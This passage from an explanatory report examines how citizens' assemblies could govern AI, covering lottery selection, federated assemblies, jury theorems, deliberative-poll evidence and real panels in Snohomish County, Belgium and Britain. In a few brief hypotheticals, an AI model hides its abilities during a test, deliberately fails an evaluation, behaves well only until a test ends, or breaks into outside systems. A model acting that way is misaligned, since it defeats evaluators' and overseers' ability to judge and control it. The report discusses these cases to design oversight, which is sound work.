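These factors matter less for groups whose members are identical in the metric. If the distance between them is 0, 2,000 times that distance is also 0, so the group gets a representative exactly like its members. Kalaycı and Micha's method could therefore work well for the neighbours if the organisers gave them all the same location and ignored everything else about them.

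The second and third guarantees give everyone the same chance of serving at some point in the series, but not the same chance of serving on any particular panel. The algorithms assign members of some groups to earlier panels to keep the running totals balanced. These unequal chances matter if the first panel makes the most important decision.

### Federated assemblies

*Federated Assemblies* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proposes building large assemblies out of smaller ones. People sign up for one or more local assemblies, which can represent a place, an issue or an identity group. Several assemblies can federate to form a parent assembly, which draws all its members from theirs. Parent assemblies can federate too, so a world assembly could eventually grow out of existing ones.

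The lottery is meant to satisfy three conditions. Everyone who has signed up for an assembly, or for any assembly below it, has an equal chance of serving on it. Each child assembly gets, on average, at least its proportional share of the parent assembly's seats. In every draw, it gets at least that share rounded down.

Rounding limits small groups. If the neighbours form one child assembly and the rest of the city forms another, their shares are 0.4 and 39.6 seats. The rest of the city is guaranteed 39 seats, and the last seat goes to a neighbour in 40% of draws, only slightly better than the 33% chance of a neighbour being seated under a plain lottery. But the neighbours do gain their own 40-member assembly, which can agree on a position before the parent assembly meets.

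A labeller who belongs to three child assemblies has the same chance of a seat in the parent assembly as someone who belongs to one. The algorithm counts that labeller as a third of a person when it works out each child assembly's share.

Halpern and colleagues prove that all three conditions are compatible when the assemblies form a simple hierarchy, such as cities within states, and each person joins only one local assembly. If people can also join assemblies on several topics within their region, the minimum number of seats may be one lower, and the proof requires some restrictions on assembly sizes. No one has proved that a suitable lottery always exists for more complicated federations. In tests on 6,400 random federations, a computer found a suitable lottery for all but 15, and the calculation didn't finish for those 15.

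An attraction of this design for AI is that affected groups define themselves, so nobody has to decide in advance whether labellers, neighbours or translators are the groups that matter, as organisers must when they reserve seats or choose a metric. But equal chances apply only to people who have signed up, so a data labeller who has never heard of the federation has no chance. Groups with money and good organisers would sign up more people and get more seats. Halpern and colleagues also leave open who would set up the assemblies and pay for them, which an AI company could afford to do but labellers on $2 an hour could not.

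## What a lay panel can judge about a technical subject

Like data labellers, people who test AI models for dangerous abilities are too small a group to claim a seat. Data labellers lose a chance to defend their interests when they are left out, but if the panel has no specialists at all, it may also get the facts wrong. Even if specialists testify, lay members still have to judge the testimony.

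### Why a lottery hardly ever picks a specialist

Suppose a country of 300 million people has 10,000 specialists in AI safety, and a plain lottery fills a panel of 100. Each seat has a 1 in 30,000 chance of going to a specialist, so the probability of seating at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/30,000)^100 = 0.33%

A country that drew a new panel every year would wait about 300 years, on average, for a panel that included a specialist. A panel would need nearly 21,000 members to have an even chance of including one.

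Organisers could reserve a seat for a specialist, but each specialist would then be about 300 times as likely to serve as anyone else. Specialists also disagree about which safety tests work, and one member can represent only one of their views.

### Whether diversity can replace expertise

Landemore has argued that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the most able people. A lottery seats people with varied backgrounds, so her argument, if correct, would be a reason to trust a lay panel's conclusions as well as its fairness. The argument relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 and summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls the theorem the cornerstone of Landemore's proposal for open democracy.

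The theorem is about problem solvers who look for the best of several solutions. They take turns, each improving the current solution or leaving it alone, until nobody can improve it. Romaniega gives an example with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting solution.

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
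| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best on its own, averaging 0.75 against 0.69 for each of the others. But two copies of Solver 1 get stuck at b whenever they start from a or b. Solvers 1 and 2 together can go from a to b to c to d, so they always find the best solution and do better than two copies of Solver 1.

Without Solver 1, Solvers 2 and 3 get stuck at c despite their different abilities, because only Solver 1 can get from c to d. If that last step is recognising that a model is hiding its abilities during a test, a panel with no specialist could fail in the same way, however diverse it is.

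Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Those assumptions guarantee that the best solver sometimes fails alone and that all the solvers together always succeed. The theorem also requires unlimited copies of each solver. In Thompson's example, a die roll picks one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six at least once. Ten thousand rolls will pick the best solver far more than fifty times, so the best fifty of those picks are all copies of the same solver. The mixed fifty win because they include all six solvers, and so include the best one too.

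Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten randomly chosen algorithms beat the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result but found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than a typical random group, and concludes that randomness helped, rather than diversity. The benefit may not carry over to a panel chosen by lottery, because every algorithm in the simulation could identify a better solution when it found one, while lay members may not recognise a better safety test even after an expert has explained it.

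The theorem also assumes that all the solvers want the same thing and that none of them ever makes a solution worse. Members of an AI panel may disagree about what they want, and a confident member can talk the others out of a correct answer. Romaniega thinks the mathematics, properly used, would favour giving more power to knowledgeable people, but this doesn't necessarily follow, because experts can share blind spots too. The example supports a more modest claim, that a group benefits from a new member who can do something the others can't. A call-centre worker can be that member when the panel discusses how AI changes call centres, but probably not when it discusses how to test a model for deception.

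### Majorities magnify errors too

Another argument for large panels comes from a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each member independently has a better than even chance of choosing the right one. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each member has a worse than even chance, the majority's chance approaches zero.

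A majority on a panel of 41 needs at least 21 votes. If each member is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is the sum, over every j from 21 to 41, of

(41 choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(41 − j)

| Each member's accuracy | Majority of 41 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 74% | more than 99.9% |
| 45% | 26% | less than 0.1% |

A small difference in what members know can therefore make a large panel almost always right or almost always wrong. Nobody can tell from the vote which kind of panel it is, because both produce similar majorities.

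These figures also depend on members making their mistakes independently. Members of an assembly read the same briefing and hear the same experts, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose the briefing has a 60% chance of being sound, and each member is right 75% of the time if it is sound and 25% of the time if it is misleading. Average accuracy is still 55%, but the majority of 41 is right only about 60% of the time, even if the panel grows to 1,001 members, because the majority is right almost exactly when the briefing is sound.

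Organisers who want more accurate decisions should therefore spend money on checking the briefing before they add seats. They could also have rival teams of experts write separate briefings for members to compare. AI could help members follow technical material. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) suggests tools that adjust explanations to each participant's background, but warns that people with different material may end up working from different facts. If one AI model writes all the versions, an error in the model could still reach everyone.

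*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that reasons for members from AI that helps them reason. A tool that weighs the competing arguments and presents a conclusion replaces members' reasoning, while one that sorts their own questions for the experts supports it and leaves members better able to notice a weak answer.

### What participants learn

Because of Condorcet's theorem, it matters how well members understand a subject by the end of an assembly. Much of the evidence on AI comes from Meta's community forums, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs as deliberative polls. Participants answer a survey, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and answer the survey again. A control group only answers the surveys.

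*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum, in which 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Another 1,108 people were in the control group. The participants came from online polling panels that people choose to join, and 39% of those invited took part.

Participants answered five factual questions before and after the forum, and the briefing contained all the answers. The share who answered correctly rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of country and question. Participants improved most on the meaning of "hallucinations", which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. In Germany, 39.5% knew this before and 60% afterwards. They learned less about how chatbots work. On that question, the share of correct answers rose from 29.5% to 37.3%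 among Americans and fell from 38.2% to 36.5% among Brazilians.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) covers the 2024 forum on AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. The forum had nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards but still found the more technical ones difficult.

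A forum in November 2025 showed the same pattern more clearly. It dealt with AI wearables, such as glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gives these results for its 319 American participants:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% |
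| What hallucinations are | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% |

The improvement on the last question is small enough to be due to chance. Such a low score could mean that most participants shared a misconception or that the question required several correct answers.

Suppose an assembly had 41 members whose errors were independent. If they knew as much about how AI models learn as the participants did before the forum, a majority would choose the right answer about 10% of the time. With the participants' knowledge after the forum, this would rise to 36%. These figures slightly understate how well a real assembly might do, because the most popular of several answers can be right without winning a majority, and because members could ask an expert.

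The knowledge tables for 2023 and 2025 cover only participants, so some of the gains may come from answering the same questions twice. For opinions, Chang and colleagues compare participants with the control group. In the United States in 2023, the change in participants' views differed significantly from the change in the control group's on only four of 36 proposals, and chance alone would produce about two such differences. The largest was 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Spain had 11 significant differences, Germany eight and Brazil seven.

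Participants may gain confidence faster than understanding. The share of Americans with no opinion on whether AI glasses should decide on their own when to record fell from 13.3% before the 2025 forum to 3.9% after it. People can object to glasses that record strangers without knowing how a model learns. But the same growth in confidence would be dangerous if members had to decide whether a safety test was reliable.

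Deliberation also tends to make people more favourable to AI. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll, with a control group, about using AI to help place refugees, guide unemployed people into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses. In Meta's 2025 forum, the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. Participants may have corrected mistaken fears, or the briefings may have made AI look better than it is. A rise in support doesn't show which happened, especially when an AI company organises the event.

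An outside advisory committee vetted the 2025 briefing, which reduces this risk. But the participants' main study aid, a chatbot that 56.5% of them used, could answer questions only from that briefing, so they couldn't use it to find out what the briefing had left out. The same AI-assisted platform also moderated all the small groups, and a fifth of participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

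A second forum that month, supported by six companies, suggests that people without much technical knowledge can judge from their own experience how much control they want over AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from India and the United States, favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier tasks if users had protections, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Whether people would notice a mistake before approving an action is a factual question that needs testing.

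### Four tasks and three decisions

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides the work of governing AI into four tasks:

- **Setting values**, including how much risk society will accept. Assemblies are well suited to this.
- **Diagnosing technical incidents.** Specialists should do this, because it requires expertise, speed and sometimes dangerous information.
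- **Choosing an emergency response.** Officials should act, within limits that an assembly has helped to set in advance.
- **Reviewing institutions.** After an incident, an assembly can judge whether officials acted legitimately.

Actual decisions about frontier AI usually involve more than one of these tasks.

| Decision | What a lay panel could settle | What specialists must find out |
|---|---|---|
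| How much risk is acceptable | Which harms matter most, and what benefits would justify the risk | How likely and how severe each harm is |
| Whether a model is safe to release | How much evidence is enough, and who has to provide it | What the model can do and whether its safeguards work |
| Whether to pause training | What should start and end a pause | Whether those conditions hold, and whether a pause would reduce the danger |

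How much risk is acceptable is mainly a question of values, but an answer may be useless without reliable estimates. Suppose a panel will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. If experts' estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the limit doesn't settle whether the model is acceptable. The panel would also have to decide how to handle the disagreement. It could require a model to meet the limit even on the most pessimistic credible estimate, but someone with technical knowledge would have to judge which estimates are credible.

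Deciding whether a particular model is safe to release is mostly a matter of diagnosis, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. If two teams of evaluators disagreed about whether a model had deliberately failed a test, most lay members would have little basis for choosing between them. But lay members could decide in advance whether companies must show that a model is safe or regulators must show that it is dangerous. That choice would affect which models are released, and lay members can understand it and have good reason to care about it.

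If a model is breaking into outside systems, the people in charge of it have to stop it at once and can't wait for an assembly. An assembly would have time to consider a six-month pause in training to let safety research catch up, but its members would need forecasts of what researchers could achieve in that time and whether rivals would keep training. If the members approved a rule in advance, officials could apply it quickly.

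Reviewing institutions also involves more technical judgement than Xiyue suggests. A panel can easily tell whether a regulator skipped a required test. Judging a regulator who dismissed a warning is harder, because the panel has to know how serious the warning would have looked to a competent person at the time. For that, the panel would need a report from investigators who don't work for the regulator.

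### Speed, secrecy and hazardous information

The discussions can be quick. Meta's 2023 forum took one weekend, although the results came out about six months later. Recruitment, briefing and analysis take most of the time. A standing panel with trained members could meet within days, but longer terms give lobbyists more time to influence the members.

A panel that reviewed unreleased models would also have to keep secrets, such as a company's training methods or a flaw that hackers could exploit. If each of 100 members independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. If only ten members saw the secrets, it would be just under 10%.

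Organisers could draw those ten by lottery from the full panel, which would keep everyone's chances equal. But a group that makes up a tenth of the population would have nobody among the ten in about 35% of draws. Security checks would also reduce the risk of leaks, though they would exclude anyone who failed or refused them.

A record of how a model answered questions about biological weapons may contain the instructions that the test is meant to keep from attackers. Lay members don't need to read them. Evaluators could tell the panel how many steps the model got right and how much it helped a beginner compared with an ordinary web search. The members would then depend on the evaluators' summary, so a second team with full access to the record should check it.

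Secrecy also makes a panel's decision harder to accept. If members can't explain why they blocked a model, everyone else has to defer to them blindly, as Lafont fears. A panel that sets public rules for all models can publish its evidence and reasons. This is another reason to have lay panels set rules rather than judge individual models.

### Combining lay members and experts

An AI assembly could combine lay people and experts in several ways, and some existing bodies already mix the two. In the United States, committees that approve research on human subjects must have at least one member whose main concerns aren't scientific. In some German criminal courts, two lay judges sit with one professional judge and can outvote the professional.

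| Design | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Experts testify to a lay panel | Members keep all the votes | They may be unable to tell which expert is right |
| Experts and lay members vote together | Experts can correct mistakes throughout the discussion | Experts get extra votes on questions of value |
| Experts estimate the effects and a lay panel chooses | Each group does what it is best at | The experts decide which options the panel sees |
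| A lay panel hires its own technical staff | Members can check what companies and regulators tell them | The members have to judge whether their staff are competent |
| Experts decide and a lay panel reviews | Decisions can be quick | The review may come after the harm |

Giving experts a few votes is a poor way to use their knowledge. Suppose a factual question has two possible answers. Five experts each have an independent 80% chance of being right, and 36 lay members are only guessing. If all 41 vote, the majority is right 68% of the time. A majority of the five experts alone is right 94% of the time, though less often if they share mistaken assumptions. The five would also hold 12% of the votes on questions of value, where their expertise gives them no special authority.

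A lay panel could do as well as the experts on a factual question by adopting their majority answer, if it could identify the experts. A better design would have experts work out the consequences of several policies and lay members choose among them. For example, suppose 50 of the next 1,000 models will be dangerous, and regulators can set a safety test at three levels of strictness.

| Test | Dangerous models it catches | Safe models it wrongly flags | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed |
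|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 2% | 15 | 19 |
| Moderate | 90% | 10% | 5 | 95 |
| Strict | 98% | 40% | 1 | 380 |

The strict test prevents four more dangerous releases than the moderate one but delays 285 more safe models, some of which might speed up medical research. Technical knowledge cannot determine which test is best, because the choice depends on how much weight each outcome deserves. Lay members can judge that without knowing how the tests work.

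### Where values and technical judgement mix

The experts who prepare such a table still make some value judgements, because they have to define "dangerous" before they can count anything. One team might include models that help trained biologists make a weapon, while another might include only models that help beginners. Someone worried about election manipulation might think both definitions miss the main danger.

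The percentages may also be wrong in a way that affects the choice. Evaluators can measure how often a test catches dangerous models only by trying it on models they already understand. A newer model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over, so the strict test could miss far more than 2% of dangerous models. Estimating how likely that is requires expertise, but whether the company or the public should bear the risk of a wrong estimate is a question of values.

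Organisers can partly address this by having the lay panel and the experts take turns. The panel first says which harms it wants the experts to count. At least two teams of experts then prepare estimates under different assumptions, and the panel asks for new options if it finds none of the first ones acceptable. When the teams disagree, panel members can check whether the disagreement would change their choice. For example, if the moderate test comes out best in both teams' estimates, the panel doesn't need to decide which team is right.

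If the two teams' figures favour different tests, lay members can't avoid the technical dispute. They could choose the option whose worst case is less bad, or adopt a temporary rule until the evaluators have run more tests. Either choice takes time to prepare, and there is more time when the rule is about future models than when a company wants to release a finished model next week.

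## What assemblies on AI have recommended and changed

Citizens' panels in Britain, Belgium, Switzerland and the United States have considered AI, but none had to decide anything as technical as which of several safety tests to use. They mostly discussed how governments, employers and schools should use AI. They made many recommendations, but there is little evidence so far that anyone in power has acted on them.

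### Rules for one county government

Local news reports led to the assembly in Snohomish County, Washington State. In 2025 two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, revealed that city officials in the region had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Two members of the county council then sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Civic Genius, a nonprofit that belongs to the National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026 to consider how the county government should use AI.

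Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative sample, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. It also hand-delivered about 250 invitations to care providers and social service organisations to reach people without a permanent address, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Members received $500 each, and the organisers provided childcare.

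The National Civic League and New America say that 40 residents took part, but KNKX, which covered the sessions, says 29. Each member worked for about 40 hours, which is 1,160 hours in total for 29 people and 1,600 for 40. New America's total of "more than 1,000" hours fits the smaller number better. If the organisers seated 40 people and only 29 stayed, the assembly lost over a quarter of its members.

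The members heard from academics, AI company leaders and a former Norwegian prime minister. They also went through a list of AI tools the county already had, such as cameras that read licence plates and a program that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. Some were annoyed that officials had adopted so many tools without consulting residents.

The members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, each of which needed 80% of the vote, as Sanford reported in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026). They want humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer emails, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also want regular audits and an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

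With 29 voters, the 80% threshold required 24 votes, so six members could block any proposal. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 23 votes (79%) and failed by one vote.

A threshold this high rejects many popular proposals. A proposal that 70% of residents would support after hearing the evidence would pass on only about 9% of randomly drawn panels of 29, while one with 90% support would pass on 94%. The 35 recommendations therefore probably have very broad support, at least among the kind of people who volunteer for an assembly, but some of the rejected proposals may be popular too.

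The organisers had some influence over what the members discussed. Several members wanted to spend more time on the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept steering them back to the county's own use of AI. Jessica Rhodes, who arrived strongly opposed to AI, complained that the facilitators were dismissive. She and a few others wrote their own list of environmental recommendations, which the facilitators added to the final report as an appendix after some argument.

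The county executive kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although a council member had suggested sending people from the IT department. Assembly members were therefore free from pressure by the officials whose work they were judging, but couldn't ask those officials whether a recommendation was practical.

Before the assembly, the council had agreed to receive the recommendations formally and, according to a Mehr Demokratie article written with the help of AI, to respond to them. The assembly's members presented their report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work, as Richmond reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026). Jared Mead, one of the sponsors, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that it would be disappointing if its members simply filed the report away. When New America advertised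 a discussion with both sponsors in November, it mentioned the 35 recommendations but no policy that the council had adopted.

### A vision for Europe

Belgium's panel considered a much broader question. The foreign ministry convened it in 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that the organisers invited 16,200 people and 1,170 (7.2%) volunteered, nearly three times the rate for the Swiss assembly on AI. The organisers then drew 60 members, balanced by language, region, age, sex, background and other characteristics. The members met for six days between February and April, and only three dropped out.

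The organisers deliberately departed from proportional representation. They reserved a third of the seats for people aged 16 to 25, partly to make up for excluding children under 16. They also sent half of the invitations to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, who volunteer less often. Even so, 47% of the members had some higher education, against a target of 41%.

The organisers asked members how AI should develop in Europe, what its risks and opportunities were, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They asked for a "vision" rather than recommendations because they expected technical proposals to become obsolete quickly. They left explanations of how AI works out of the programme because they saw the members' expertise as social and human.

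The panel agreed on nine key messages, with a few abstentions and votes against. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach pupils to use it critically, and every European to have the right to access it. They warned that a few mostly non-European companies had too much power over its development. They also asked decision-makers to follow up on their work, and were surprised that the Belgian media had taken so little interest in it. That supports Lafont's worry that a panel can deliberate without the rest of the public taking part or even noticing.

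Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the sessions, consider the panel an example of "citizenwashing", in which officials use citizens to make existing policy look democratic. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* says that most of the experts gave positive views of AI, and that the organisers invited no critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. A moderator cut off a participant who asked why a session on defence had discussed the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. The organisers also changed the selection of experts for the last weekend because they thought the members had been too critical of AI early on.

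The members became more favourable to AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and their agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. There was no control group, but the panel probably contributed to a change this large in two months. The change doesn't show that the choice of experts was responsible, since people in other deliberations on AI have also become more positive.

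Petit and Oleart's claim that the results replicate the interests of big technology companies is less convincing. The members called monopolies a danger to democracy, suggested a tax on robots to pay for training and wanted artists to receive compensation when AI imitates their style. An AI company would not obviously take these positions. *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, also acknowledges some differences between the members' concerns and the EU's AI Act. The panel had no chance to resolve them, because negotiators had agreed on the act in December 2023, more than two months before the first session.

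The organisers hoped the panel would instead inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which leaders adopted in June 2024. At the final session, an official guaranteed only that the ministry would pass the members' work on to politicians. Any overlap between the agenda and the members' priorities is weak evidence of influence, because Petit and Oleart found that most of the panel's messages fitted existing EU policy.

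### Two British events

When the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023, a separate series of events, the AI Fringe, widened the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI. *People's Panel on AI* describes how the campaign group Connected by Data brought 12 members of the public to the Fringe. They met online for two hours, then spent four days in London attending events, trying out AI tools and questioning experts. On the last day they presented recommendations to government, industry, academia and civil society.

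Connected by Data calls the members representative but doesn't explain on its project page how it chose them. A panel of 12 is in any case too small to mirror the population well. If the members were drawn by a plain lottery, a group that makes up a tenth of the population would have no one on the panel 28% of the time.

The government hadn't convened the panel, so it didn't have to reply. Some members spoke at a technology industry summit the next month, and three later joined a discussion with representatives of 11 businesses. According to UKAIRS, a British AI research symposium, the panel also worked with Public Voices in AI, a project on public attitudes. These contacts gave the members a chance to influence companies and researchers, which is much less than a change in policy.

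The one-day Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, held in spring 2026, was not a citizens' assembly. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a "stakeholder assembly" of 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, and doesn't mention a lottery.

Its participants wanted a trust fund for communities near new commercial data centres and a legal requirement that companies using Scottish health data provide a public benefit. They also wanted the British government to set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI. People whose jobs involve AI policy may well know which proposals are practical, but their support for a standing assembly doesn't show that randomly selected citizens would want one.

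### Consultations without an assembly

AI companies have also asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used principles from about 1,000 Americans to refine a model. Landemore reports that this model gave less biased answers in some areas than one that followed the company's own principles. The advice had a quicker and more concrete effect than anything the assemblies achieved, because the company that asked for it could also act on it.

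But Anthropic remained free to go back to its old method. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, with help from outside experts and the model itself but not from the public. In 2025 the company had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to get from it. The interviews collected far more opinions than an assembly could, but only from the company's own users.

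OpenAI's 2023 Democratic Inputs programme funded methods of gathering public input rather than a decision. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, but Landemore says the programme fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. Landemore also wants Meta to turn its community forums from one-off pilots into a permanent institution.

California opened Engaged California, an online consultation programme, to every resident in May 2026 and published a report on AI in October. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release, and another wanted to force companies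 to "open up their black box".

The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy. They will add to a framework that includes SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI. That law was already in force when the statewide consultation opened, so it isn't evidence that residents' answers changed anything. Because people chose to take part, the themes may also reflect the priorities of residents who already had strong views on AI.

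### Frontier development or everyday use

| Case | Participants | Time | Main subject | Promise to participants | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 12 members of the public, unclear how chosen | Four days and an online meeting | Events alongside the AI Safety Summit | None known | Invitations to speak and advise |
| Citizens' panel, Belgium, 2024 | 60, by lottery | Six days | AI's future in Europe | Officials would pass the report on | No clear policy change |
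| Citizens' assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40, by weighted lottery | Four days | AI in society | None known | None known |
| Civic assembly, Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 or 40, by lottery | About 40 hours | The county's own use of AI | The council would receive the report and, by one account, respond | Recognition by the council |
| Data and AI Exchange, Edinburgh, 2026 | 99, no lottery mentioned | One day | Skills, infrastructure and health data | None known | None known |
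| Engaged California, 2026 | Any resident who wished | Months, online | State policy on AI | The report would help to guide policy | None known |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Not an assembly | Principles for a model | None known | A refined model |
| Democratic Inputs, OpenAI, 2023 | Ten funded teams | Not an assembly | Ways to gather public input | None known | Prototypes |

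None of the first four panels focused mainly on frontier development. The British panel came closest in its timing, but the Fringe set out to cover more than frontier safety. The Belgian members discussed who controls AI development and wanted the EU to lead on global agreements. But as Petit and Oleart point out, their question was based on the assumption that development would continue, so they weren't asked whether it should slow down. The Swiss members called for limits on what AI systems can decide on their own, but only in a preamble.

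This is partly because conveners ask about things they control. Snohomish County can require its employees to disclose AI-written emails, but it has no say over when OpenAI releases a model. An assembly on frontier development would need a convener with some power over the companies. California has that power but consulted volunteers rather than people chosen by lottery. The European Commission also has it and often convenes randomly selected citizens. However, its latest panel was about democratic resilience, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. At the global level, the Citizens' Track on AI was still holding workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

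The panels' subjects were also too modest to test Landa and Pevnick's warning about bribery, since no company stood to lose much from a county's rules on email or a set of messages to the EU. Organisers' influence is easier to observe because it doesn't depend on the panel having power. In both Belgium and Snohomish County, facilitators limited what members could discuss, although members still added some points of their own to the final report.

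### Follow-up in Ireland and France

Of the four panels, only the Snohomish assembly may have had a commitment to respond to its recommendations, and no government has clearly adopted a recommendation because one of them made it. The record is much better in the OECD's data, where authorities carried out most of the recommendations in about three quarters of the cases with a known outcome.

Snohomish County may need more time, since the assembly's members presented their report only five months ago. Ireland's referendum on same-sex marriage took place 15 months after the Convention on the Constitution finished its work in February 2014. The Belgian panel ended more than two and a half years ago and the British one three years ago, so lack of time is a less convincing explanation for them.

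Ireland's assemblies also had an easier route to a result, because they could recommend a specific constitutional change and the government could put it to voters. A Belgian minister who agreed with the panel's whole report would still have to work out which law to change, and would need other EU countries to agree to many of the changes.

France's climate convention shows that a strong promise isn't enough. Macron's "without filter" promise was much stronger than any the AI panels received, yet the climate bill still disappointed many members. They could at least compare the bill with their own list of proposals, which Belgian members can't do because nobody can say exactly when Europe has ensured that AI helps workers without replacing them.

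The Snohomish recommendations are specific enough that readers can check whether they are adopted. A rule on disclosing AI-written emails would be the easiest to adopt, but the council might have passed it anyway after the news reports of 2025. An oversight board that includes residents would be better evidence of the assembly's influence, because it would cost money and give people outside the government a continuing role in decisions that officials had been making alone.
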